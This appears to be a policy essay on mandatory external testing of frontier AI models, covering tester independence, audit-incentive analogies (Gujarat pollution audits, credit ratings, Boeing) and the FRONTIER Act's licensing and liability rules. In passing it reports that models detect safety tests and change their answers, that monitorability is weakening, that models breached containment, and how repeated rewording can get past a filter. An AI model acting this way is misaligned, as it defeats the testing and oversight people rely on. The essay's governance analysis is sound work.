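A model can also do well on a test and fall short in practice. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, yet Fable scored 17 points higher on the real tasks.

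*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of AI ability with data that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside the companies. The estimates implied that models could handle tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google did, at an 80% success rate. The comparison is rough, because Naam converts one benchmark score into another before comparing it with the companies' figures, and employees may give AI unusually awkward jobs. But it suggests that tests can exaggerate danger as well as miss it, and a false alarm could delay a harmless model for a month.

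### Passes that go out of date or mean less

Even an accurate test result describes only one version of a model on one date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to the model, the surrounding software or users' behaviour can make an audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. People can also build better tools around an unchanged model, so it may have an ability in June that testers correctly found to be missing in March.

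The UK's AISI also reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that recent models often suspect they are being tested. OpenAI has found the same in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently with real users.

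A weak test makes a pass less informative. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would misbehave in serious use, and that well-behaved models always pass the test. If the test catches nine out of ten badly behaved models, a pass should lower the official's estimate to about 2%. If it catches only three out of ten, a pass should lower it only to about 15%. A failure is equally strong evidence of misbehavior in both cases, because only badly behaved models fail.

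### The false-assurance argument

Critics conclude from this that a compulsory test could be worse than none. A weak test will let some dangerous models through. Officials and customers will then treat a pass as proof of safety, and the developer's managers may relax their precautions.

If passing a test permits release or protects the company in court, as certification would under California's SB 813, managers have a strong reason to do what the test demands and little more. A report that only informs an official is less likely to have that effect. Legislators could reduce this incentive by attaching consequences to a failure without granting privileges for a pass. Halden would then have to fix a danger that testers found, but it couldn't use a clean report as a defence if the testers missed one.

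Critics also need to compare mandatory external testing with what would happen without it. People would still see reassuring results, mostly from tests that developers ran on their own models. Compulsory outside testing would make things worse only if it increased people's trust by more than it improved on those internal tests. That could easily happen if the government endorsed Halden's microbiology quiz, but it is much less likely if biologists spend three weeks on serious testing.

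### Which replies answer which problem

Supporters of mandatory testing have four main replies, and none of them deals with both the shortage and the weakness of the tests.

One response is to certify the developer's processes instead of a snapshot of its model. If an auditor confirms that Halden retests its models after every major change and that a named manager can stop a release, the finding should still hold after the next update. Accountants and consultants can also do much of this work, so it is the best short-term answer to the shortage of testers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* offers a prototype, with set interview questions for everyone from executives to users and a rubric for grading both the process and its results. The paper reports encouraging results from trials on a document-tagging tool and a housing allocation system, and from interviews with six experts.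 But neither system resembles a frontier model, and the paper assumes, without trying to prove it, that better processes lead to better systems. A well-run company could still follow its procedures carefully while using a biology test that is useless.

Stating a confidence level, as the AI Assurance Levels do, answers the worry about false assurance and needs hardly any extra staff, though it doesn't improve the test itself. Testers should state how many attempts they made, with what tools, over how long, and how large a danger they would probably have noticed. In the example above, they could write that 20 failures don't rule out a success rate of up to 14%. Readers may ignore such caveats, so the law should require them in the same paragraph as the conclusion.

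Continuous testing deals with models that change. Brundage and colleagues would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring of anything that changes daily. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer held. This is a good answer to the problem of outdated reports, which they call "stale PDFs", but it makes the shortage of testers worse. Putting six evaluators inside each of the five largest developers would take 30 people, nearly the whole staff of METR. Running a saturated benchmark more often also doesn't make it more informative.

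Using AI to do some of the testing is the most promising answer to the shortage. Claude searched Anthropic's transcripts after the cyber incidents, a job too big for any human team, and AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI uses "auditing agents" to look for misbehaviour. Models can already apply a known test at enormous scale, but they are still bad at the harder job of deciding what to test. Their judgment is also questionable, since Hong found in Epoch's trial that they preferred their own output to better human work.

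Using AI to monitor other AI also poses difficulties. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent and found many of them weakening, some faster than the UK institute had expected. If every auditor used the same monitoring model, they could all miss the same fault at every developer. Licensing bodies could test automated auditors with the same planted flaws they give human applicants, and require people to recheck a random sample of what the AI had passed.

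Models got a good deal better at designing evaluations in about a year, so AI may soon help make tests better as well as more numerous. But the most capable AI auditors would probably run on models from the companies being tested, so Halden's auditor would at least need to use another company's model.

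## Who should test, and who should choose and pay the tester

An auditor that ran on Halden's own model would have an obvious conflict of interest. Human auditors can have subtler ones, which most laws and bills try to address by requiring the tester to be "independent". But a tester can be independent in one respect and compromised in another.

### What makes a tester independent

A tester's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it, who can dismiss it and who controls its report. It also depends on where the tester's staff hope to work next.

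Suppose Halden, an AI developer, hires a firm called Marlow for its yearly audit. Halden pays a fixed fee in advance, so Marlow earns the same whatever it finds, and Marlow sends its report straight to the regulator, so Halden can't withhold it. But Halden provides 40% of Marlow's income and can hire another firm next year, and Marlow's lead auditor would like a job at Halden for twice the salary. These incentives can lead Marlow to give Halden the benefit of the doubt even if nobody offers a bribe.

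Some evidence supports the worry about jobs. In 2016 Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that credit analysts who left to work for companies they had rated had inflated those companies' ratings shortly before moving.

Testers who take no money from developers can still depend on them. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, and no developer can dismiss its staff, but a developer can give the institute less access in future. Charitable funding isn't necessarily neutral either. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to AI safety work, both invested in Anthropic. That doesn't make the organisations they fund dishonest, but anyone writing a strict conflict-of-interest rule would have to decide whether their donations count as industry money.

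The three main proposals for who should do the testing have different weak points:

| | Government tester | Licensed private verifier (FRONTIER Act) | Industry-funded body (Hassabis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the tester? | Congress or the administration | The developer, from a list of licensed firms | Nobody, since there is only one |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | The developer | Mostly the industry |
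| Who can dismiss the tester? | The administration can replace its leaders | The developer can apparently switch firms; the government can revoke a licence | Unspecified, though the government would supervise it |
| Who controls the report? | The government | The verifier sends it to the government and the developer; the developer redacts the public version | Unspecified |
| Where can its staff go next? | Often to a developer, within federal ethics rules | Left to later regulations | Unspecified |

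### Government testers

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy would run the tests. Sexton, writing for the think tank Third Way, considers a similar role for CAISI, which would let safer models through and stop those with unacceptable risks. An agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, would run Anthropic's proposed release gate. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants the agency to start with the power to block models.

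Developers neither choose nor pay a government tester, so it is more independent of them than any other kind of tester. Sexton adds that a government tester could use classified information more easily than a private firm could.

Its weakness is political control. Sexton's example is the export order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but was treated very differently, and Anthropic had earlier fallen out with the Pentagon. Sexton says it looked possible that officials were punishing Anthropic, but doesn't claim to know.

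The contrast between the two companies is weaker than Sexton suggests. 杨, in *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, reports for a Chinese financial news site that OpenAI had to make major changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies complained that officials had overreacted. Customers still could not tell whether officials had acted on test results or out of a grudge.

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. Agency leaders have traditionally had fixed terms so that a president can't easily remove them. Fixed terms now offer less protection, because President Trump has dismissed members of several independent commissions since 2025.

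### Licensed private verifiers

The idea behind the FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations (IVOs) goes back at least to 2019, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". In these markets, the government decides what result it wants and licenses private firms to achieve it. Developers must hire one of these firms but can choose which. Fathom has since helped get the idea into bills such as California's SB 813.

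Supporters expect private verifiers to change their methods faster than an agency could, and to pay enough to attract good people. Sexton notes that private verifiers could also make safety judgements somewhat more independent of the White House.

Developers may choose the most lenient verifier. Halden, for example, might well prefer a quick, painless report to an excellent biology test. Supporters of IVOs reply that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier that lowers its standards, but this works only if the government finds out. Sexton warns that badly designed IVOs could become rubber stamps, since the laboratories they assess would pay them.

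### An industry-funded body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the whole industry should fund a single testing body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, who have to join and pay fees. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

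In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests a standards body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set the benchmark scores that define a frontier model, and would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test these models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States, wherever its developer was based.

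Hassabis's plan is bolder than "self-regulation" suggests. He would let developers help design the early tests, but wants the body to eventually write its own secret ones so that companies can't train their models to pass. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the risks became serious enough.

If there were a single body, developers could not shop for a lenient tester, and if its fees were compulsory, they could not threaten to stop paying. They could still influence the body collectively. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so most contribute only a small share of its budget. But five large AI developers might supply most of a standards body's money, much of its technical advice and many of its future employees.

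Nguyen and colleagues raise this concern too. FINRA's public board members must outnumber its industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members develop conflicts of interest of their own. They would split the body's work and its funding:

- Only money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what counts as "safe" and "tested".
- Developers would pay for shared testing tools that every evaluator could use.
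- Organisations with a record of public-interest work would run the tests. The examples are RAND, for its national security expertise, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, for its knowledge of civil rights.

They would also tie funding to access in multi-year agreements, so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw either. The split is sensible because whoever defines "safe" has more influence than whoever buys the computers. But it doesn't settle who would pay the evaluators, which is the source of most of the conflict.

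Giving a private body too much power also creates a legal problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private organisation probably can't hold that power unsupervised. A standards body that could keep a model off the American market would need similar government review.

#### What happened to the White House plan

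Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Hassabis's rivals, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, praised the idea. Hassabis told Axios that the body should ideally be running before the end of the year.

The administration was already considering a similar body, an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft the plan, and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it, according to 杨's account of the same report. The industry would fund the body, which would answer to the SEC. Nobody had decided what the body would test or what the SEC, which has no background in testing AI models, would contribute.

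Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but the effort stalled (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" instead of a testing body. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Bessent as a member. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, used to chair the SEC and so knows FINRA well. The proposal for a self-regulatory organisation could therefore return, but that is a guess based on who is on the force.

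### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers much better evidence about who should pay auditors than the scandals usually cited. Scandals show that a system failed, but not what would have fixed it. In the experiment, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how factories got their auditors, and measured what happened.

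Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit.

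Factories chose their auditors and paid the fees. They reported paying about $500 on average for an audit, whereas a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800. At the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

#### The experiment

The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

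1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover an honest audit and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges revisited a random 20% of the sites without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, and took the same measurements again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to these re-checks. The most accurate half got about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

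The researchers also re-checked some factories under the old system, to find out how truthful ordinary audits were.

#### The results

Ordinary audits were unreliable. At factories under the old system, auditors reported that about 85% of readings met the legal limits, but re-checks found that about 56% did. Many invented readings fell just below the limit, presumably because such a reading attracts less attention than a much lower one. For smoke particles, 73% of auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

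The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. The same firms told the truth more often when they had an incentive to, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The drop in air pollution was small enough that it could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the overall effect, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme readings.

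Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is because factories changed their behaviour in response to honest reports only where they expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

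Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the extra cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at about $7,300. According to 3ie, which helped fund the study, the regulator approved changes to its scheme in 2012. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that new 2015 guidelines require random assignment.

#### How far the results apply to AI

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues doubt that a higher fee would have achieved much without the re-checks, because auditors could simply have kept the money. The trial lasted only two years, and given more time auditors might have found ways to collude with the people checking them.

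Legislators evidently don't find it obvious that auditors do better when the companies they audit don't choose and pay them, since Illinois has just enacted an audit law under which the developer does both. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) thought anyone could have guessed the result of the factory trial, and called the old system a "straw-man" baseline. That may be a fair complaint about spending research money on the trial.

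Pollution differs from AI most in having a true value, which a second person can measure at the same pipe a few days later. Another team can check Marlow's report that Halden's model failed a biology test by repeating the test on a saved copy of the model. But if Marlow reports that Halden's overall precautions are adequate, a second assessor may disagree simply because experts differ. An accuracy bonus would then reward assessors for guessing the other assessor's opinion.

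The FRONTIER Act might also begin with only two or three licensed IVOs, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. If five very large developers each got two reports a year, re-checking 20% of the ten reports would mean two re-checks a year, too few to reveal that an IVO was consistently lenient. It would be better to repeat a few important tests from every report.

Moving an AI assessor to a new client every year would also waste effort, because learning how a large developer works could take months. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business. Three years seems reasonable for an IVO, as long as the developer can't end the assignment early because it dislikes a report.

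### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until about 1970, investors paid for these ratings. The agencies then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Those companies could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. At the same time, regulators increasingly relied on ratings to decide what banks and other institutions could safely hold.

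In the 2000s, credit rating agencies gave their top rating, triple-A, to huge numbers of securities built from American home loans. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Nguyen and colleagues consider this the closest analogy to AI developers paying their own evaluators.

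Payment by issuers doesn't explain the entire failure, because the agencies also used poor models and shared the belief that house prices wouldn't fall nationwide. But two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that financial incentives affected ratings. One found that, within a single agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings were more accurate than the staff who dealt with the business side. The other compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one and found a larger gap between their ratings when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

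Congress nearly adopted something like the Gujarat reform. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Al Franken's proposal that a board, not the issuer, should choose which agency gave certain complex securities their first rating. Industry opposed it, and the final law asked the SEC to study the idea and act on it if appropriate. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never created the board. Issuers still choose and pay the rating agencies, which suggests that such a system is hard to change once a profitable industry has grown around it. If Congress wants a public body to assign AI assessors, it should set up that arrangement before there are IVOs to lobby against it.

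### Aircraft certification at Boeing

American aircraft makers do much of the work of certifying their own planes. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. It once appointed these employees individually and dealt with them directly. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected them and its managers supervised them.

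Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. A House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to this fault in a simulator in 2012, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew of the result, but the committee found no sign that they told the agency.

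These employees had a legal duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt potential "undue pressure", and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and banned managers from interfering with their work.

American airlines went from 2009 to 2025 without a major fatal crash while the FAA delegated much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all of that work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year.

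The Boeing case is a poor argument against IVOs, because an IVO's staff wouldn't work for the developer. It is a better argument against the EU AI Act's basic rule, which lets a provider's own employees carry out the required tests. It also supports one modest protection for embedded evaluators. When METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices, for example, only METR should decide their pay and promotions.

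### The FRONTIER Act's rules on conflicts

Under the U.S. House bill, developers would choose and pay both kinds of outside examiner. The bill addresses the resulting conflict of interest unevenly.

For the yearly compliance audit, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor's report must also disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. If Marlow's lead auditor owned Halden shares, the report would have to disclose them, but the bill doesn't clearly require the auditor to sell them or step aside.

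The bill mostly leaves the rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. An IVO would have to report where its money comes from, check its own staff and leaders for conflicts, and prove its independence from the AI industry before getting a licence. It would then have to certify in every report that it had no conflicts. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether IVOs were independent.

These requirements are useful, but the bill's IVO provisions don't repeat the ban on linking fees to results. They also don't stop a developer from replacing its IVO after an unfavourable report, or set a minimum period before an assessor can take a job with a company they assessed. The Under Secretary could fill these gaps by regulation. There is a model for the waiting period: since 2002, American law has required certain financial auditors to wait a year before taking senior finance jobs with their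 clients. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomes the bill but thinks it still lacks "truly independent verification".

The requirement that an IVO be independent of the AI industry is also hard to reconcile with its source of income. If an IVO's only clients are five AI developers, all its income comes from the industry. The Under Secretary would have to treat assessment fees as acceptable and other industry money as suspect, which is roughly how financial auditing works. It would be simpler for developers to pay into a common fund and let the Under Secretary pay the IVOs. The bill already has the Under Secretary collect fees from large developers to cover the cost of registering them, so Congress wouldn't have to create a new way to charge them.

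The Under Secretary could also assign the IVOs. Developers would object that they could no longer refuse an assessor they didn't trust with their secrets. To address this, the Under Secretary could let the developer strike one name from a list of qualified IVOs, or challenge an IVO for a specific reason such as a poor security record, and then pick at random from the rest. With only two licensed IVOs, striking one would let the developer choose its assessor, so the developer would have to rely on challenges until more firms entered.

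The bill includes something close to Gujarat's re-checks. The Under Secretary could use extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. But this power is optional, and the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do the work. Congress could strengthen it at little expense by requiring another IVO or a government team to repeat part of every report. An IVO that expected someone to rerun its tests within a month would have a strong reason to run them properly the first time.

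#### Losing a licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that verified an unsafe model without warning of the problem, lost its independence, or used obsolete methods.

Officials may hesitate to make a finding that triggers a mandatory penalty. The accountancy firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its work for the energy company Enron, leaving four big auditors. When one of the four, KPMG, admitted wrongdoing over tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors settled instead of putting it on trial, and many observers thought they feared losing another firm. If only two IVOs exist, revoking one licence could leave several developers without an assessor. Fines and temporary suspensions would be easier to impose.

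The rule could also discourage an IVO from admitting its own mistakes. Suppose Marlow has become an IVO and discovers in March that its January report missed a serious flaw. The bill requires Marlow to report this, but the exception for IVOs that warned of a problem doesn't apply if the failure results from a deficiency in Marlow's assessment. Marlow might therefore be supplying the evidence used to revoke its licence. Congress should protect an IVO that promptly corrects an honest mistake.

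#### Immunity from lawsuits

If a model that a licensed IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, the bill would bar people from suing the IVO for their losses, with one exception. People who suffered serious physical injury, or the families of those who died, could sue in federal court if the IVO's "willful misconduct" had caused the harm.

Victims who sued an IVO would rarely win. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of emergency vaccines, under which even gross negligence isn't enough. Victims would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases. They couldn't demand the IVO's internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request. An IVO that had met its obligations under the bill and the government's rules would win automatically.

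The exception doesn't cover property. Suppose Marlow knowingly hid a flaw in Halden's model, and the model then destroyed $2 billion of other companies' equipment without injuring anyone. Those companies couldn't recover anything from Marlow. They could still sue Halden, since this immunity protects only IVOs, and prosecutors could charge Marlow's staff with lying to the government.

The case for immunity is that, without it, many of the best evaluators might not apply for a licence. After a catastrophe, lawyers would have good reason to sue the IVO as well as the developer, even if the IVO's work had been excellent. A small organisation such as METR would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims of an epidemic, and insurers might refuse to cover it at a reasonable price.

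Credit ratings offer some support for this fear. In July 2010 a new law exposed rating agencies to greater liability for ratings that appeared in certain bond prospectuses. The main agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings, the market for some new bonds froze, and within days the SEC allowed issuers to leave the ratings out. Since even these large, profitable agencies withdrew, small AI evaluators would probably withdraw even faster.

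The case against immunity is that it removes one of the few penalties that don't depend on officials noticing a problem and wanting to act. Standard & Poor's settled lawsuits over its mortgage ratings for nearly $1.4 billion in 2015, and Moody's settled for $864 million in 2017. Governments brought those cases, and brought them years too late to prevent the crisis, but the cases gave the agencies a reason to take more care. An IVO that wants to keep its client has little financial reason to be strict if it faces neither lawsuits nor a realistic threat to its licence.

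The supporters are right that unlimited liability would leave few assessors, but that is a better argument for capping damages than for near-total immunity. Congress could let victims sue for gross negligence up to, say, ten times the IVO's yearly fee from that developer, and require the IVO to carry insurance for that amount. If Marlow earned $10 million a year from Halden, its liability would be capped at $100 million. Victims of a catastrophe would still have to seek most of their compensation from Halden, but Marlow's insurer would want to know how good Marlow's biology tests were before covering it. There is no good reason to cap damages for deliberate fraud, or to treat ruined property differently from injured people in fraud cases.

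## Why a regulator would need its own technical staff

The threat of losing its licence will keep Marlow honest only if somebody in government can tell a lenient report from a careful one. Even if private firms do all the testing, officials still have to set standards, license the testers, read their reports, rule on redactions and decide what to do in an emergency. Those decisions need technical judgement. If officials rely on the companies they regulate for that judgement, it isn't independent, and if they rely on colleagues with other jobs, those colleagues may be unavailable when they are needed most. The regulator should therefore employ its own specialists and keep them on this work.

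This makes a good case for a small team. Whether a regulator needs a large one depends mainly on how much testing its officials do themselves.

### What officials have to decide

Suppose Marlow reports that Halden's biology filter is adequate because it blocked 97% of dangerous questions. A lawyer at the regulator can check that the report arrived on time and disclosed any conflicts of interest. A machine-learning specialist would ask how often the testers reworded a question after the filter blocked it. If each rewording has an independent 3% chance of getting through, someone who tries 50 has a 78% chance of at least one success. A biologist would ask whether the questions that got through covered the steps where beginners usually fail. Without specialists to ask these questions, the regulator would accept the report without learning that a patient attacker could get past the filter in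 an afternoon.

Officials need the same knowledge when they write the rules for safety frameworks and licences. An official who couldn't design a biology test would probably adopt a developer's. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. Definitions also take longer than legislators expect. Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure that still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

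Officials need technical knowledge to rule on redactions, because if Halden claims that a paragraph would help attackers, they have to know whether it would. They also need it to judge settlements. According to Lawfare, a provider under scrutiny in the EU can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. If Halden offered to add a second filter, officials would have to work out whether it would catch what the first one missed, since two filters trained on the same data might well let the same questions through.

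A regulator would have the least time to find technical help in an emergency. After an emergency referral from an IVO, the Secretary of Commerce might have only days to decide whether to suspend a model. A mistaken suspension could cost a large developer hundreds of millions of dollars, but people could die if the Secretary wrongly declines to suspend the model.

A regulator needs technical staff for emergency referrals, which can't wait while it hires outside experts. It also needs officials who know enough to distrust a report before they hire anyone to examine it. Many of its other decisions require no technical expertise. Anyone can see that Halden missed a deadline or published no audit summary. In a penalty case a year after the event, an attorney general could hire expert witnesses to prove that a developer broke its framework, and judges who aren't engineers already rely on such witnesses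 to decide technical disputes.

### Whose judgement officials could borrow

Developers know their models best, so officials will always be tempted to rely on them. Khan notes that the US government has classified intelligence, secure computers and weapons expertise, but lacks model access, the latest methods and the developers' talent. OpenAI has proposed that CAISI develop its methods with the companies. Khan regards this as a choice made for speed, since the government could acquire what it lacks and evaluate models alone.

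Anthropic's letter to Congress about the July break-ins shows the risk of relying on a developer's explanation. The company blamed a misconfigured test environment and later acknowledged faults in the models as well. The letter may have been an honest first impression, but a lawmaker without independent advisers had no good way to tell that it was incomplete.

Independent experts outside government are a better source, and the EU has the most developed arrangement for using them. Its Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent AI experts, whom the Commission appointed in a personal capacity in June 2026. The panel's warnings can lead the AI Office to evaluate a model. The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser.

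The panel has already been useful. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, its members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), a question that takes some knowledge of the field to ask.

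Once an investigation has asked good questions, someone has to read the answers, notice what is missing and write back the next day. A body that meets every few months can't do that. The panel first met in person on 23 November, when it was still working out the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

A regulator doesn't need in-house staff just to get independent technical advice, because academics and nonprofits can provide it. In-house staff are worth having mainly because they are available every day and remember earlier cases.

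### What "dedicated" adds to "expert"

An expert is someone who can judge a test of a frontier model. A dedicated expert does this as their main job, in a team with its own budget, and their managers can't easily reassign them.

Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes how the United States, by contrast, spread the work over many agencies through two presidential directives in June 2026. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI finds. Both are working with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. One of the directives, an executive order, gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role.

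These agencies have other work to do. CISA defends civilian government networks, and it has lost about a third of its staff in a year. In a large AI-enabled attack, its experts would be busy restoring systems when someone needed to examine the model. IFP reports that CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release. Horizon runs a fellowship that places technologists in government, so it has an interest in describing a shortage, but CISA's staff losses would matter whoever reported them.

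The same problem can arise inside a single agency. The AI Office has six units, whose subjects include robotics, health and "AI for societal good". According to the OECD, the office's mandate goes beyond enforcement and includes representing the Commission in international AI forums. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, also made the office the sole supervisor of AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model, and of AI in very large online platforms. Officials who could be checking a cyber evaluation may therefore have to handle a complaint about an unlabelled chatbot instead.

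Still, sharing experts makes sense for some subjects. A regulator may need a nerve agent specialist for only a few weeks a year, and a good one would soon get bored reading audit reports the rest of the time. IFP expects CAISI to build its tests for biological, chemical and nuclear risks with agencies such as the Department of Energy, whose weapons laboratories already have the experts and classified facilities. The best arrangement is probably a dedicated staff who understand models and evaluations, with a right to call on weapons specialists when needed.

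A dedicated team does not automatically have influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government's export order took the model offline, but its findings seem to have mattered little in that decision, which emerged from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. No statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities, so nobody has to listen to it. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write those responsibilities into law.

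### What exists now

| Body | Funding | Total staff | Staff on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million (2025 figure) | Over 140 (June 2026) | About 40 in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds |
| UK AISI | Just under $90 million a year, inferred from a comparison with CAISI (July 2026) | More than three times CAISI's | Advanced AI is its whole remit |
| CAISI | About $15 million (fiscal year 2026) | No more than about 43 if the whole budget paid for staff (estimate) | Most of its work, alongside standards and foreign AI |
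| California, New York and Illinois agencies | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |

#### The AI Office

Reports of the AI Office's size differ depending on whether they give planned staff, current staff or only those implementing the AI Act. In May 2024 the European Commission planned for more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. That December, *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) reported about 85, of whom only around 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted over 200 within a year.

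The office reached its original staffing target by June 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in a parliamentary answer that it had over 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). About a month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for the safety and compliance units together, which is the fairest count of people who enforce the act.

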